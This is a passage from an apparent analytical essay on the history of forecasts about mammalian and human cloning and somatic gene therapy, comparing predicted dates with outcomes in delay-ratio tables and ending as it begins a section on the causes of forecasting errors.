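Scientists could be wrong in the other direction too. In 1981 Karl Illmensee in Geneva and Peter Hoppe in Maine reported three live mice cloned from the cells of early embryos. Other laboratories couldn't repeat the result. James McGrath and Davor Solter, at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, tested it with a better method.

A newly fertilised mouse egg has two small nuclei, called pronuclei, one from the egg and one from the sperm. Earlier researchers had pierced the egg to remove them, which often killed it. McGrath and Solter softened the cell's internal skeleton with drugs, which let them draw out the pronuclei in a small bag of membrane without breaking the surface. They then used an inactivated virus to fuse the donor nucleus to the emptied egg. As a check, they swapped pronuclei between fertilised eggs. The handling itself did little harm, since nearly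 all of those eggs grew into blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that are ready to implant.

They then put in nuclei from older embryos. Embryos given nuclei from the two-cell stage sometimes developed into blastocysts, but those given nuclei from four-cell embryos, eight-cell embryos or the inner cells of a blastocyst did not. In *Science* in December 1984 they concluded that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible".

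The experiment was sound, and it was good evidence against the 1981 claim. It showed that one kind of recipient cell, a fertilised mouse egg with its pronuclei removed, could not reset a nucleus that had passed the two-cell stage. The conclusion covered all mammals and every kind of simple transfer, which the data didn't. Two features of the set-up turned out to matter:

- By the time an egg has been fertilised and its pronuclei have formed, many of the proteins that can reset a nucleus have collected inside them. Removing the pronuclei removes these proteins as well. An unfertilised egg still has them in the body of the cell.
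- Mouse embryos switch on their own genes very early, at the two-cell stage. Sheep embryos wait until they have about eight to sixteen cells, which gives a transplanted nucleus more time to reset.

Steen Willadsen, working in Cambridge, transferred nuclei from eight-cell embryos into unfertilised sheep eggs and reported live lambs in *Nature* in 1986, about fifteen months after McGrath and Solter's claim of impossibility. In 2007, researchers at Harvard cloned mice using fertilised eggs that were in the middle of dividing, when their reprogramming proteins are free in the cell again. McGrath and Solter's finding still holds for the procedure they used.

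But many biologists still believed a weaker version, that an adult mammal's cells had changed too much to produce a clone. As the biologist Ledbetter explained in 1997, Gurdon's transplants had developed least when the donor cells came from mature adults, so perhaps complex animals did lose information that an embryo needs. Dolly, who was cloned from an adult sheep's cell, disproved this.

### Dolly

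Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, began with embryo cells. Gosden, who knew the team, credits Campbell in *Bring on the Clones* with the key insight of matching the donor cell's stage in its division cycle to the egg's. An unfertilised egg contains proteins that dissolve the membrane of an incoming nucleus and then make the nucleus copy its DNA. If the donor cell has already copied its DNA, the nucleus may copy it again, leaving the embryo with damaged or surplus chromosomes. The Roslin team therefore starved the donor cells of nutrients until they stopped growing and rested with their DNA uncopied.

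In 1995 this produced two lambs, Megan and Morag, from embryo cells grown in the laboratory. For Dolly the team took udder cells from a six-year-old ewe. The embryologist Bill Ritchie did the transfers. He slipped a whole donor cell, rather than a bare nucleus, under the transparent coat of an emptied, unfertilised egg and fused the two with an electrical pulse. The team kept the embryos in the tied-off oviduct of a temporary host for about six days, then checked which had developed and moved those into surrogate ewes.

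The team made 277 reconstructed embryos, put 29 of them into 13 ewes and got one lamb, born on 5 July 1996 and announced the following February. Novak and colleagues point out that the success rate is 0.36% counting all the embryos and 3.4% counting only those transferred. Both figures appear in print, so it is easy to overstate or understate the difficulty by a factor of ten. Wilmut told Congress that in earlier work with embryo cells, three of five lambs had died soon after birth, and that similar experiments on people would be "totally unacceptable".

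The low rate was partly a problem of technique. Novak and colleagues report that later work with the same line of donor cells produced live births from 13% of transferred embryos with Dolly's method and 20% with newer treatments. Researchers have raised the rate from 1–3% to 23.5% in mice and from 7% to 23.6% in cattle by adjusting the chemical marks that keep genes switched off. The rate in pigs rose only from 0.3% to about 2%, so success in one mammal is a poor predictor of success in another. Across species, published rates still average below 1–3%.

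### The macaques and the risk to people

Primates took the longest to clone. In 2003 a group led by Gerald Schatten in Pittsburgh reported 716 attempts with rhesus monkey eggs and no pregnancy, and warned that reproductive cloning of primates might prove unachievable "with current approaches". The warning was still accurate after somebody cloned a primate, because it covered only the methods of the time.

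In January 2018 Qiang Sun, Mu-ming Poo and colleagues in Shanghai announced two cloned crab-eating macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. They injected messenger RNA for an enzyme that removes some of the marks silencing the donor's genes, and added a drug that loosens the packaging of the DNA. They tried this with two kinds of donor cell.

| Donor cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Survived infancy |
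|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from a fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| from adults | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

Cloning a living adult would require adult cells, which are covered in the second row. Twenty of the 22 pregnancies in that row ended without a live birth, and both newborns died soon afterwards. Fetal cells, in the first row, were more successful but still took 21 surrogates to produce two infants. The same Shanghai group announced a healthy cloned rhesus macaque in 2024, also from fetal cells.

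The macaque numbers are the closest evidence available for people, but they don't carry over directly, because IVF has taught doctors much more about human eggs and pregnancies. If human cloning took as many eggs as Dolly did, and each donor gave about a dozen, one baby would require more than twenty donors and over a dozen surrogates, most of whom would miscarry. UnHerd (2018), in a piece on why no human clone had appeared, also gives the shortage of eggs and surrogates as a main reason. The Center for Genetics and Society's *First monkeys and then us* argues that the controversy of the early 2000s faded partly because nobody could clone monkeys, and that it might now revive.

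Clones that survive the first weeks do reasonably well. Four sheep cloned from the same cell line as Dolly reached old age, and researchers have recloned one line of mice through 25 generations without a clear loss of health. Almost all the danger comes during pregnancy and around birth, so the survivors' health is little guide to how many others died.

### Announcements after 1997

Dolly made human cloning seem feasible, and several people soon said they were willing to try it. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had run a company offering embryo transfer to infertile women, announced in January 1998 that he would open a human cloning clinic. He said the first pregnancy could come within about 18 months if he raised the money. He had no laboratory and no animal results, and the clinic never opened.

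In January 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, a reproductive specialist in Kentucky, said they would produce a cloned baby within about two years. In April 2002 Antinori said a patient was eight weeks pregnant with a clone, and later that year he said a birth was due in January 2003. He never presented a child. Zavos announced in January 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but admitted weeks later that she was not pregnant.

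Clonaid belonged to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity by cloning. In early 2001 they were among the groups aiming to clone a person by the end of that year. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid's head, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, told reporters in Florida that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before. She promised independent DNA tests, and Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, agreed to arrange them. He suspended the arrangements on 6 January 2003 because his experts had not been given access to the family, and said that the story might be an elaborate hoax to publicise the movement. Clonaid later claimed further births but never allowed a test of any of them.

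A DNA test could confirm a real clone within days, because the clone's nuclear DNA would match that of a donor who is years older. The lack of tests is therefore strong evidence that the claims were false.

| Forecast | Event | Date named | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 1971 | birth of a cloned human | 1991–2021 | no verified birth | at least 1.1 to 2.7 |
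| McGrath and Solter, 1984 | mammals cloned by simple nuclear transfer | never | lambs in 1986 from embryo cells, Dolly in 1996 | none; the event came |
| Seed, 1998 | first cloned human pregnancy | mid-1999 | no verified pregnancy | at least 19 |
| Antinori and Zavos, 2001 | birth of a cloned human | about the start of 2003 | no verified birth | at least 12 |
| Clonaid, 2001 | birth of a cloned human | end of 2001 | unproven claim in 2002 | at least 25 |

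The ratios for the last three are very large because the horizons were so short. They reflect how boldly these people spoke, and averaging them with Watson's would make biologists look ten times worse at forecasting than they were.

### Cloning for medicine

Most scientists who defended human cloning around 2001 wanted to use it to treat patients, not to produce babies. They would make a cloned embryo from a patient's cell, grow it for about five days and take out its embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. These cells would match the patient, so the immune system should tolerate them. Supporters hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue in people with Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal injuries.

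The promises made for cloning were large and mostly undated. According to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Stem Cell Research*, Michael West, who headed Advanced Cell Technology in Massachusetts, told a Senate subcommittee in August 2001 that nuclear transfer was a "gift" to mankind and a "miracle". The institute opposes research that destroys embryos and picks its quotations accordingly, but the testimony is on the record. That November, West's company announced the first cloned human embryos. The most advanced had reached six cells, and an embryo needs about a hundred before stem cells can be extracted.

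Then Woo Suk Hwang, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, seemed to succeed. He reported in *Science* in 2004 that he had derived a stem cell line from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made eleven more, matched to individual patients. South Korea issued a postage stamp to mark the achievement. Hwang's patient-matched cells topped *Scientific American*'s list of the leading trends of 2005, according to a later Gizmodo article. The list ran in the December issue, and his results were discredited that same month.

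Several people helped discredit them. A former member of his laboratory contacted *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the Korean broadcaster MBC, whose reporters began checking the cell lines. In November 2005 Schatten, senior author on the second paper, broke with Hwang over how he had obtained eggs, and Hwang admitted that junior researchers had donated some. Anonymous scientists on a Korean biology website then noticed that photographs supposedly showing different cell lines were duplicates. In mid-December a co-author said publicly that Hwang had faked the lines.

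Seoul National University ran DNA tests and reported in January 2006 that none of the claimed stem cell lines came from a cloned embryo. Hwang's team had used more than 2,000 human eggs. *Science* retracted both papers. The university did confirm that his group had cloned an Afghan hound, Snuppy, in 2005. Both stem cell papers had passed peer review because reviewers check whether the data support the conclusions and generally assume that the data are real.

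In 2011 a New York team got stem cells from human eggs only by leaving the egg's own chromosomes in place, so the cells carried three sets of chromosomes and did not match the patient. In May 2013, about twelve years after the peak of the promises, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon succeeded with eggs whose chromosomes they had removed, using donor cells from a fetus and an infant. Others managed it with adult cells in 2014. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist who had supported cloning for research, said the work settled whether the method worked in people and had "no clinical relevance".

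He said this because there was an easier way by then. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto had turned ordinary mouse skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes, and in 2007 he did it with human cells. The method needs no eggs or embryos. Wilmut announced that year that he was leaving cloning for it, and California's stem cell agency, which voters had set up in 2004 partly to pay for cloning research, has not funded a programme of that kind since 2010. In September 2014 a Japanese woman with failing sight became the first patient to receive cells made this way. Researchers still wanted patient-matched cells, but they no longer needed the cloning that people had argued about to make them. Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize with Gurdon, whose tadpoles had first shown that a specialised cell can return to an unspecialised state.

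Scoring the 2001 promises requires deciding whether they were about stem cells from cloned embryos or stem cells matched to patients. Scientists did produce stem cells from cloned embryos, but these made little difference. By then, they had already produced patient-matched stem cells by other means.

### The laws, and what exists in 2026

Governments reacted within days of the news about Dolly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March 1997 and asked an advisory commission for a report. In June the commission recommended a moratorium of three to five years, mainly because the technique was unsafe. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against reproductive cloning for signature in January 1998. Japan banned reproductive cloning in 2000, with prison terms of up to ten years. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman, but let licensed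 researchers study cloned embryos for up to 14 days. Germany already prohibited both the implantation and the research.

The United States never passed a federal ban on human cloning, although almost every politician who spoke on the subject opposed cloned babies. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to outlaw all human cloning, including for research. The Senate split between that bill and a narrower one, and neither became law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, the National Academies recommended a ban on reproductive cloning in January 2002. The members of the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended the same that July, but they also split over cloning for research, voting 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* was still arguing for a ban in 2015. The current restrictions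 are a prohibition on federal funding, a mix of state laws, and the FDA's position that anyone attempting human cloning needs its permission.

The same dispute prevented a treaty. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning at the United Nations, but a group of countries led by the United States and Costa Rica would not accept a ban that didn't also cover research cloning. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. China voted against the declaration, but in 2021 it made implanting a cloned human embryo a crime.

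Animal cloning meanwhile became a business. Novak and colleagues count 56 species and subspecies with at least one live birth or hatching. Companies in the United States, China, South Korea, Argentina and elsewhere clone cattle, polo horses, detection dogs and pets. In 2024 a black-footed ferret cloned from an animal that died in 1988 had two kits, which brought lost genes back into an endangered species. Someone has also cloned argali, a wild sheep with huge horns, for illegal trophy hunting.

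No one has verified the birth of a cloned human. A secret birth is conceivable, since the child would look like any other, but in nearly thirty years nobody has come forward with a DNA match. Bans on human cloning may partly explain this, as may the deaths of the infant macaques cloned from adults.

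## What was forecast about gene therapy, and what happened?

Doctors now treat patients with somatic gene therapy, so many forecasts about it can be compared with an actual arrival date, unlike most forecasts about artificial wombs and human cloning.

### Getting a gene into a cell

Loose DNA rarely gets into a cell on its own. Enzymes in the blood break it up, and its electric charge keeps it from crossing the cell's outer membrane. Viruses cross easily because they have to enter a cell to reproduce. The usual carrier, or vector, is therefore a disabled virus with the therapeutic gene in place of the genes it needs to multiply. The cell uses the new gene to make the protein the patient lacks.

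According to *Approved cell and gene therapy (CGT) products*, a guide from the NEWDIGS research programme at Tufts Medical Center, treating cells in a laboratory and returning them to the patient (ex vivo treatment) is particularly useful for blood and immune cells. Putting the vector straight into the body (in vivo treatment) is typical for organs such as the heart, brain or lungs.

The idea is simple but was hard to carry out. The vector has to reach enough of the right cells. In some blood diseases a few corrected stem cells can rebuild a whole population, but a treatment for muscular dystrophy has to reach muscles all over the body. Vectors also have limited room. The adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small and mostly harmless virus that is now the usual choice for in vivo treatment, holds about 4,700 letters of DNA. The coding part of the gene that is faulty in Duchenne muscular dystrophy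 is about 11,000 letters long, so the approved treatment carries a shortened version.

The immune system is the next problem, because it evolved to stop viruses. It may destroy the vector, attack the treated cells or react strongly enough to kill the patient. Many adults already have antibodies to AAV from ordinary infections, and a first dose usually produces so many that a second won't work.

The last difficulty is where the gene ends up. A retrovirus inserts it into a chromosome, so every descendant of the treated cell inherits it. But nobody chooses the spot, and the inserted gene can land beside a gene that controls growth and switch it on. AAV mostly leaves its gene loose in the nucleus, which is safer. But dividing cells gradually lose the gene, so AAV works best in long-lived cells, such as those of the eye, nerves and muscle.

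### The 1990 trial and the forecasts around it

According to the Daily Telegraph (1991), W. French Anderson, of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had been writing about gene therapy since June 1968, when people thought him a crackpot. It also said that the first trial, in September 1990, fulfilled a prediction he had made in *Science* in 1984. The article gives no target year for the prediction, so this counts as a correct prediction without a delay ratio. Anderson's trial was the first with official approval. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried to treat two women with a blood disorder in Israel and Italy without his university's permission, and he lost his post as head of department for this.

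The patient in 1990 was Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old who had inherited two faulty copies of the gene for adenosine deaminase (ADA). Without this enzyme, a waste product builds up and kills immune cells. On 14 September, Anderson, Michael Blaese and Kenneth Culver infused her with some of her own T cells, into which a retrovirus had inserted a working copy of the gene. They repeated the infusions for about two years, and treated a second girl from early 1991.

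T cell counts rose to normal and both girls did well. But doctors were also giving them PEG-ADA, a synthetic form of the missing enzyme, and never stopped, so nobody could say how much the gene therapy had contributed to their health. Some scientists therefore call the results ambiguous, according to the trade magazine GEN. The trial did show that doctors could put a gene into a person's cells and that it would keep working there for years.

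By June 1995 over 600 patients had enrolled in some 130 trials worldwide. Anderson, now at the University of Southern California, told a conference in Boston that there had been no "reported or reportable side-effects", according to BioWorld (1995). In the same speech he made several forecasts:

- His laboratory hoped to have a vector for breast cancer and begin studies in primates "within a year", and to start its first trials in patients "in two or three years".
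- Doctors would be able to screen many of a person's genes within a decade, and all 65,000 "over the next century".
- The treatment that would "really revolutionize medicine" was "decades" away. A doctor would inject genes that found the right cells, went into the chromosome in the normal way and came under proper control.

The forecast that such a treatment was decades away has held up best. Thirty years later, a baby in Philadelphia received an injection that corrected a gene in place in his liver. Reading genes became possible much faster than he expected. He had allowed a century, but people turned out to have only about 20,000 genes, and by 2014, 19 years later, a laboratory could read all of a person's DNA for about $1,000. He also wanted to know whether each gene was working at its best level, which is harder. For breast cancer, he predicted only when a trial would start, and 31 years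 later the FDA has not approved any gene therapy for the disease.

Jeff Goldsmith, a health-care consultant who called himself a futurist, made a bolder forecast than Anderson. In March 1994 he told Health Progress, a Catholic hospital journal, that the technology to insert new genes into the body would be available "for some illnesses within five years", or by 1999. He thought it might affect disease as powerfully as antibiotics had. The first gene therapy that doctors could prescribe anywhere was Gendicine, a cancer treatment that China approved in 2003. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012 and the United States in 2017. If "available" means that doctors can prescribe it, the delay ratio is about 1.9 for China, 3.7 for Europe and 4.7 for the United States.

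In a 2019 essay, Goldsmith blamed "lay analysts, though not the scientists themselves" for underestimating how complicated genetically linked diseases are. He recalled that around 2002 William Neaves, who headed a research institute in Missouri, had said that definitive solutions needed about "a hundred years of hard work". Some scientists were that cautious, but the NIH found in 1995 that others had helped to create the false impression.

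### The NIH review of 1995

Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, asked an outside panel to examine the field, on which the agency was spending about $200 million a year. The panel reported in December 1995, six months after Anderson's speech. It found that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit to patients, despite many anecdotes of success. It also found that the vectors were poor and that researchers understood too little about how they interacted with the body. It advised researchers to go back to basic research on both problems.

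The panel also criticised how researchers had described their work, concluding that expectations of the trials then under way "have been oversold", as quoted in Blackman's article *Promises, Promises*. The public wrongly believed that gene therapy was already highly successful. David Valle, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins, described a patient who thought gene therapy was "right around the corner" and so gave up a restricted diet that could have saved his eyesight.

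Anderson himself had ended his June speech by saying that gene therapy had "a lot of hype but also a lot of hope". The panel was also hopeful about the long run. Its advice implied a long wait but gave no dates, so we cannot score it against Goldsmith's five-year forecast.

### Jesse Gelsinger, and the boys in Paris and London

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia. His case was mild, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania safety trial meant to help babies with the fatal form. Doctors infused a high dose of an adenovirus, a relative of the common cold virus, into the artery supplying his liver. His immune system reacted throughout his body, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

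The FDA found that the researchers had treated him although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The NIH then asked other groups using adenoviruses about their own trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them as the rules required. Anderson's 1995 statement about side effects was therefore less reassuring than it sounded. A forecaster who relied on the published record would have underestimated the danger.

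The first convincing cures came soon afterwards. Roberts notes in *Psst! Gene Therapy Research Lives* that nothing as dramatic happened for about a decade after 1990, partly because researchers had so few tools. Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo in Paris treated boys with another inherited immune deficiency, X-linked SCID. They corrected bone marrow stem cells instead of T cells. In this disease, only corrected cells could respond to the signals that make immune cells multiply, so a small number of them grew into a working immune system. In April 2002 the team reported that several of the children had nearly normal immunity without a replacement drug.

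Later that year one of the boys developed leukaemia. The retrovirus had inserted itself near LMO2, a gene that can drive the growth of immune cells, and the virus's strong on-switch had turned the gene on. The growth advantage that made the treatment work may also have helped the cancer. According to *Gene Therapy, DNA's Past, RNA's Future*, on the biologist William Haseltine's website, five of the twenty boys in the French trial and a similar British one developed leukaemia, and one of them died. Most of the survivors, including boys who recovered from the cancer, kept working immune systems. In January 2003 the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells.

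Researchers responded by removing the virus's on-switch and moving to lentiviruses, a group of retroviruses that tend to insert in less dangerous places. These changes reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Skysona is a lentiviral treatment for a fatal brain disease, and in 2024 doctors reported blood cancers in 7 of the 67 boys who had received it in trials.

### Collins's forty-year outlook

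Around the time that scientists published the first drafts of the human genome, Francis Collins, who led the public project, predicted what genetics would achieve by 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040. Twenty years later, GEN asked specialists to judge his predictions and concluded that they had been "fairly accurate overall".

Collins predicted that gene therapy would be successful for a few conditions by 2010. GEN wrote that this had come true "just a little later than he expected", citing the FDA's 2017 approval of Luxturna for a rare inherited blindness. But seven years is a long delay for a ten-year forecast. By 2010, doctors had restored the immune systems of children with X-linked SCID and ADA deficiency and improved the sight of patients with the blindness that Luxturna treats. Collins was therefore right if success means that patients in trials got better, but wrong if it means a product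 on sale, since the FDA's *Approved Products* page of August 2009 stated that the agency had not yet approved any human gene therapy.

The forecasts for 2020 did not depend on inserting genes. Collins expected cancer therapy to target the molecular fingerprint of each type of tumour. The oncologist Jesse Salk told GEN that doctors routinely choose drugs that way for some cancers, but that researchers have probably found only a minority of the fingerprints. Collins also expected doctors to check how a patient's genes affect a drug before prescribing it. Mary Relling, who worked on such testing at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, said this was still "relatively rare". The tests were cheap by then, but many doctors did not know how to act on the results and insurers did not always pay.

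Collins was far too cautious about the price of reading DNA. He expected a complete genome to cost under $1,000 by 2030, but the sequencing company Illumina said it had reached that price in 2014, a delay ratio of about 0.5. Sequencing is done on samples in a laboratory, so engineers can read millions of fragments at once, repeat any that fail and sell a better machine a year later. A gene therapy has to work inside a patient, often at the first attempt, and doctors may need years to find out whether it was safe.

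The forecast for 2040 is that "gene therapies and gene-based drug therapies will be available for most diseases". By September 2026 the FDA had approved 20 gene therapies for inherited diseases, covering 16 different diseases. "Gene-based drug therapies" might include any drug designed with the help of genetics, so a generous scorer could judge the forecast correct in 2040 even if few people had ever received a new gene. Scientific American's *Gene Therapies Will Cure Many a Disease* described a scenario for 2063 in which regulators have approved a gene therapy for each of more than 1,200 single-gene disorders. Reaching that number from 16 by 2063 would take about 32 newly treatable diseases a year.

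### The first approvals

The European Commission approved Glybera, a gene therapy from the Dutch company uniQure, in November 2012. It treated a disorder that affects only one or two people in a million and causes fat to build up in the blood and inflame the pancreas. The company had tested it on just 27 patients, and the European regulator's advisers had rejected it repeatedly before recommending it.

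In 2016 Europe approved Strimvelis for ADA deficiency, the disease that Ashanti DeSilva had. It corrects stem cells instead of T cells, and most patients no longer need the replacement enzyme. The approval came 26 years after the first attempt to treat the disease with gene therapy.

The United States followed in August 2017, approving Kymriah for leukaemia. Doctors make this CAR-T therapy by taking a patient's T cells and adding a gene for a receptor that recognises the cancer. Luxturna, approved that December, was the first American product to replace a faulty inherited gene in the body. A surgeon injects AAV under the retina, where it has to reach only a small area and immune responses are unusually weak.

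In December 2023 the FDA approved two treatments for sickle cell disease. One of them, Casgevy, was the first to use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place (FDA, 2023). Researchers first showed how to use CRISPR for editing in 2012. Collins's list did not mention gene editing, as GEN points out, so his forecasts missed one of the most important developments of the forty years they covered.

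### The FDA's forecast about itself

On 15 January 2019, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Peter Marks, who ran the division that licenses cell and gene therapies, wrote that they "predict that the FDA will be approving 10 to 20" new ones a year by 2025 (Gottlieb and Marks, 2019, reprinted in *New FDA Policies on Developing Safe, Effective Cell and Gene Therapies*). They based this on the therapies then in development and on how often such products succeed in trials. The agency had more than 800 active applications to test these therapies on people, and expected over 200 new applications a year by 2020. Gottlieb and Marks compared the moment to the late 1990s, when antibody drugs took off.

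This forecast is one of the best in the comparison to score because it gives a number and a year, and it comes from officials who had confidential data on every product in development. Their agency also made the approval decisions, although it could approve only what companies submitted.

This count uses FDA's list of licensed products, *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, which had 53 entries at the end of August 2026. It leaves out nine entries for umbilical-cord blood from different blood banks. It includes cell therapies with no altered gene, because the forecast covered them too. It excludes decisions that widen the use of an existing product, such as the July 2026 extension of Casgevy to children aged two and older.

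| Year | New cell and gene therapy products |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 |
| 2026, to late September | 6 |

The five approved in 2025 were Encelto for an eye disease, Zevaskyn for a skin disease, Papzimeos for growths in the airway, Itvisma for spinal muscular atrophy and Waskyra for an immune deficiency. FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals* gives the dates. Five is half the lower end of the forecast, and different counting rules would barely change the total. Including a nerve graft that contains no living cells and is not on the agency's list makes six. Itvisma has the same active ingredient as Zolgensma, approved in 2019, but doctors inject it into the spinal fluid of older patients, so a strict count might exclude it, leaving four.

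The six approved in 2026 were Kresladi, Otarmeni, Tregzi, Tudriqev, Genglycos and Fayuvi. Fayuvi is too recent for the August list, but the FDA (2026) announced on 17 September that it had approved the therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood brain disease. To reach ten, the agency would have to approve four more by the end of December.

FDA approvals rose, as forecast, from one product in 2019 to eight in 2024, but no year has come close to 20. Some products that looked close to approval failed late or needed a second attempt. In 2025, manufacturing problems stalled the gene therapy now called Fayuvi, from Ultragenyx, which also makes Genglycos, according to Kansteiner (2026), in *Ultragenyx, after FDA speed bump, lands 1st gene therapy nod*. Lupkin (2026), in *A family's fundraising for gene therapy research pays off*, describes a family who waited 13 years for a treatment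 after their daughter's diagnosis in 2013, raising money for it throughout. In November 2026 the FDA rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy for the second time and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*.

| Forecast | Event | Date named | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
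| Goldsmith, 1994 | gene insertion available for some illnesses | 1999 | China 2003, Europe 2012, United States 2017 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| Anderson, 1995 | reading all of a person's genes | by about 2095 | about $1,000 in 2014 | about 0.2 |
| Collins, about 2000 | gene therapy successful for a few conditions | 2010 | successes in trials by 2010; first US products in 2017 | 1 or less, or about 1.7 |
| Collins, about 2000 | complete genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | 2014 | about 0.5 |
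| Collins, about 2000 | gene-based treatments for most diseases | 2040 | not yet due | none yet |
| Gottlieb and Marks, 2019 | 10 to 20 approvals a year | 2025 | 5 in 2025; 6 by late September 2026 | at least 1.1 |

### Approval is not the same as use

Glybera cost about €1 million, and uniQure let the drug's licence lapse in 2017 after only one patient had received it commercially. Pfizer won approval for Beqvez, a $3.5 million treatment for the bleeding disorder haemophilia B, in April 2024. It dropped Beqvez less than a year later, when no patient had received it outside a trial. Beqvez was still on the FDA's list in August 2026, so a count of approvals includes a product nobody can get.

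Prices are high because companies must recover development costs from very few patients, each of whom pays only once. Luxturna cost $850,000 for both eyes at launch and Zolgensma $2.1 million. Lenmeldy, for a fatal nerve disease in children, was priced at $4.25 million in 2024. Goldsmith wrote in 2019 that gene therapy was "extremely unlikely" to transform medicine within two decades if prices reached seven figures, and they have. Bluebird bio, which won three American approvals, withdrew from Europe in 2021 after failing to agree on a price with German insurers. The company was once worth around $10 billion, and its shareholders sold it in 2025 for well under 1% of that.

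Doctors had given Zolgensma to more than 4,000 children by 2024, and CAR-T therapies to tens of thousands of cancer patients. Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease, has spread much more slowly. Doctors gave it to only about 40 people outside trials in roughly the first two years after its approval, although about 100,000 Americans have the disease. Collecting and editing a patient's stem cells takes months, and the patient then needs chemotherapy strong enough to destroy the bone marrow before doctors return the edited cells.

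Regulators can also narrow an approval. Elevidys, a $3.2 million AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was available to patients who could no longer walk until two teenagers died of liver failure in 2025. That November the FDA limited it to patients who can walk and added its strongest type of warning, for liver injury, according to CGTLive's *Therapy Status Board* (2026). Immune reactions to high doses of vector were still killing patients 26 years after one killed Jesse Gelsinger.

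### A treatment for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe shortage of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia. About half of babies with the condition die early. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Kiran Musunuru at the University of Pennsylvania designed a treatment for his particular mutation in about six months. The treatment used a base editor, a relative of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

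They packed the instructions for making the editor into tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus. Droplets injected into a vein collect in the liver, and because they have no viral shell, the immune system does not block a second dose. KJ received his first dose in February 2025 and two more by April. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine, though his doctors did not call him cured. The corrected gene stays in its normal place under its normal controls, much as Anderson had imagined in 1995. So far this works well only in the liver.

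One baby's treatment shows that a personalised gene therapy is possible, but it is little evidence of when thousands of people will have one. A company cannot run a conventional trial for every mutation if some have only a single patient. In October 2026, the FDA published a plan for approving therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes the plan as part of a wider effort to speed up personalised treatments.

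### Edited embryos

The main expert statements on germline editing gave conditions rather than dates. In April 2015 Junjiu Huang's group in Guangzhou reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. CRISPR cut the intended gene in 28 of the 54 embryos tested, but only a few had the right repair, and there were unwanted changes elsewhere. The group stopped because the method was too immature. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy using germline editing until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies said that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict rules and after much more research.

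In November 2018, less than three years after the summit, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, because the girls' father had the virus. Doctors could already prevent such a father from infecting his child, so the girls gained little from the risk. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene.

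Chinese investigators confirmed the births, which sets this announcement apart from Clonaid's. They also confirmed a further pregnancy, which produced a third child in 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

The summit's statement described what responsible researchers should do, and anyone who read it as a forecast would have expected a wait of many years. It took only one researcher who ignored it to start a pregnancy with edited embryos, and he did so without solving the technical problems it had listed. In September 2020 an international commission set up by scientific academies concluded that nobody should attempt another such pregnancy until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do.

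## How can scientific, legal and publicity causes be told apart?

A forecast can get the date wrong for three kinds of reason. A technical error happens because the science was harder or easier than the forecaster thought. A regulatory error happens because law, licensing, funding bans or ethical refusal changed the pace. A hype-driven error happens because the forecaster or the press gained from a striking claim. Forecasters who were wrong tend to blame regulators, and critics tend to blame hype, so each diagnosis needs a test that doesn't rely on either group's account.

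### Three tests

One way to identify a technical error is to check whether anyone had the laboratory or animal result that the forecast needed by the due date. Goldsmith forecast that gene therapy would be available by 1999, which required a treatment that clearly made patients better. Nobody had one that year, so the science was late. When an event happens early, the same check shows which result came sooner than the forecaster expected.

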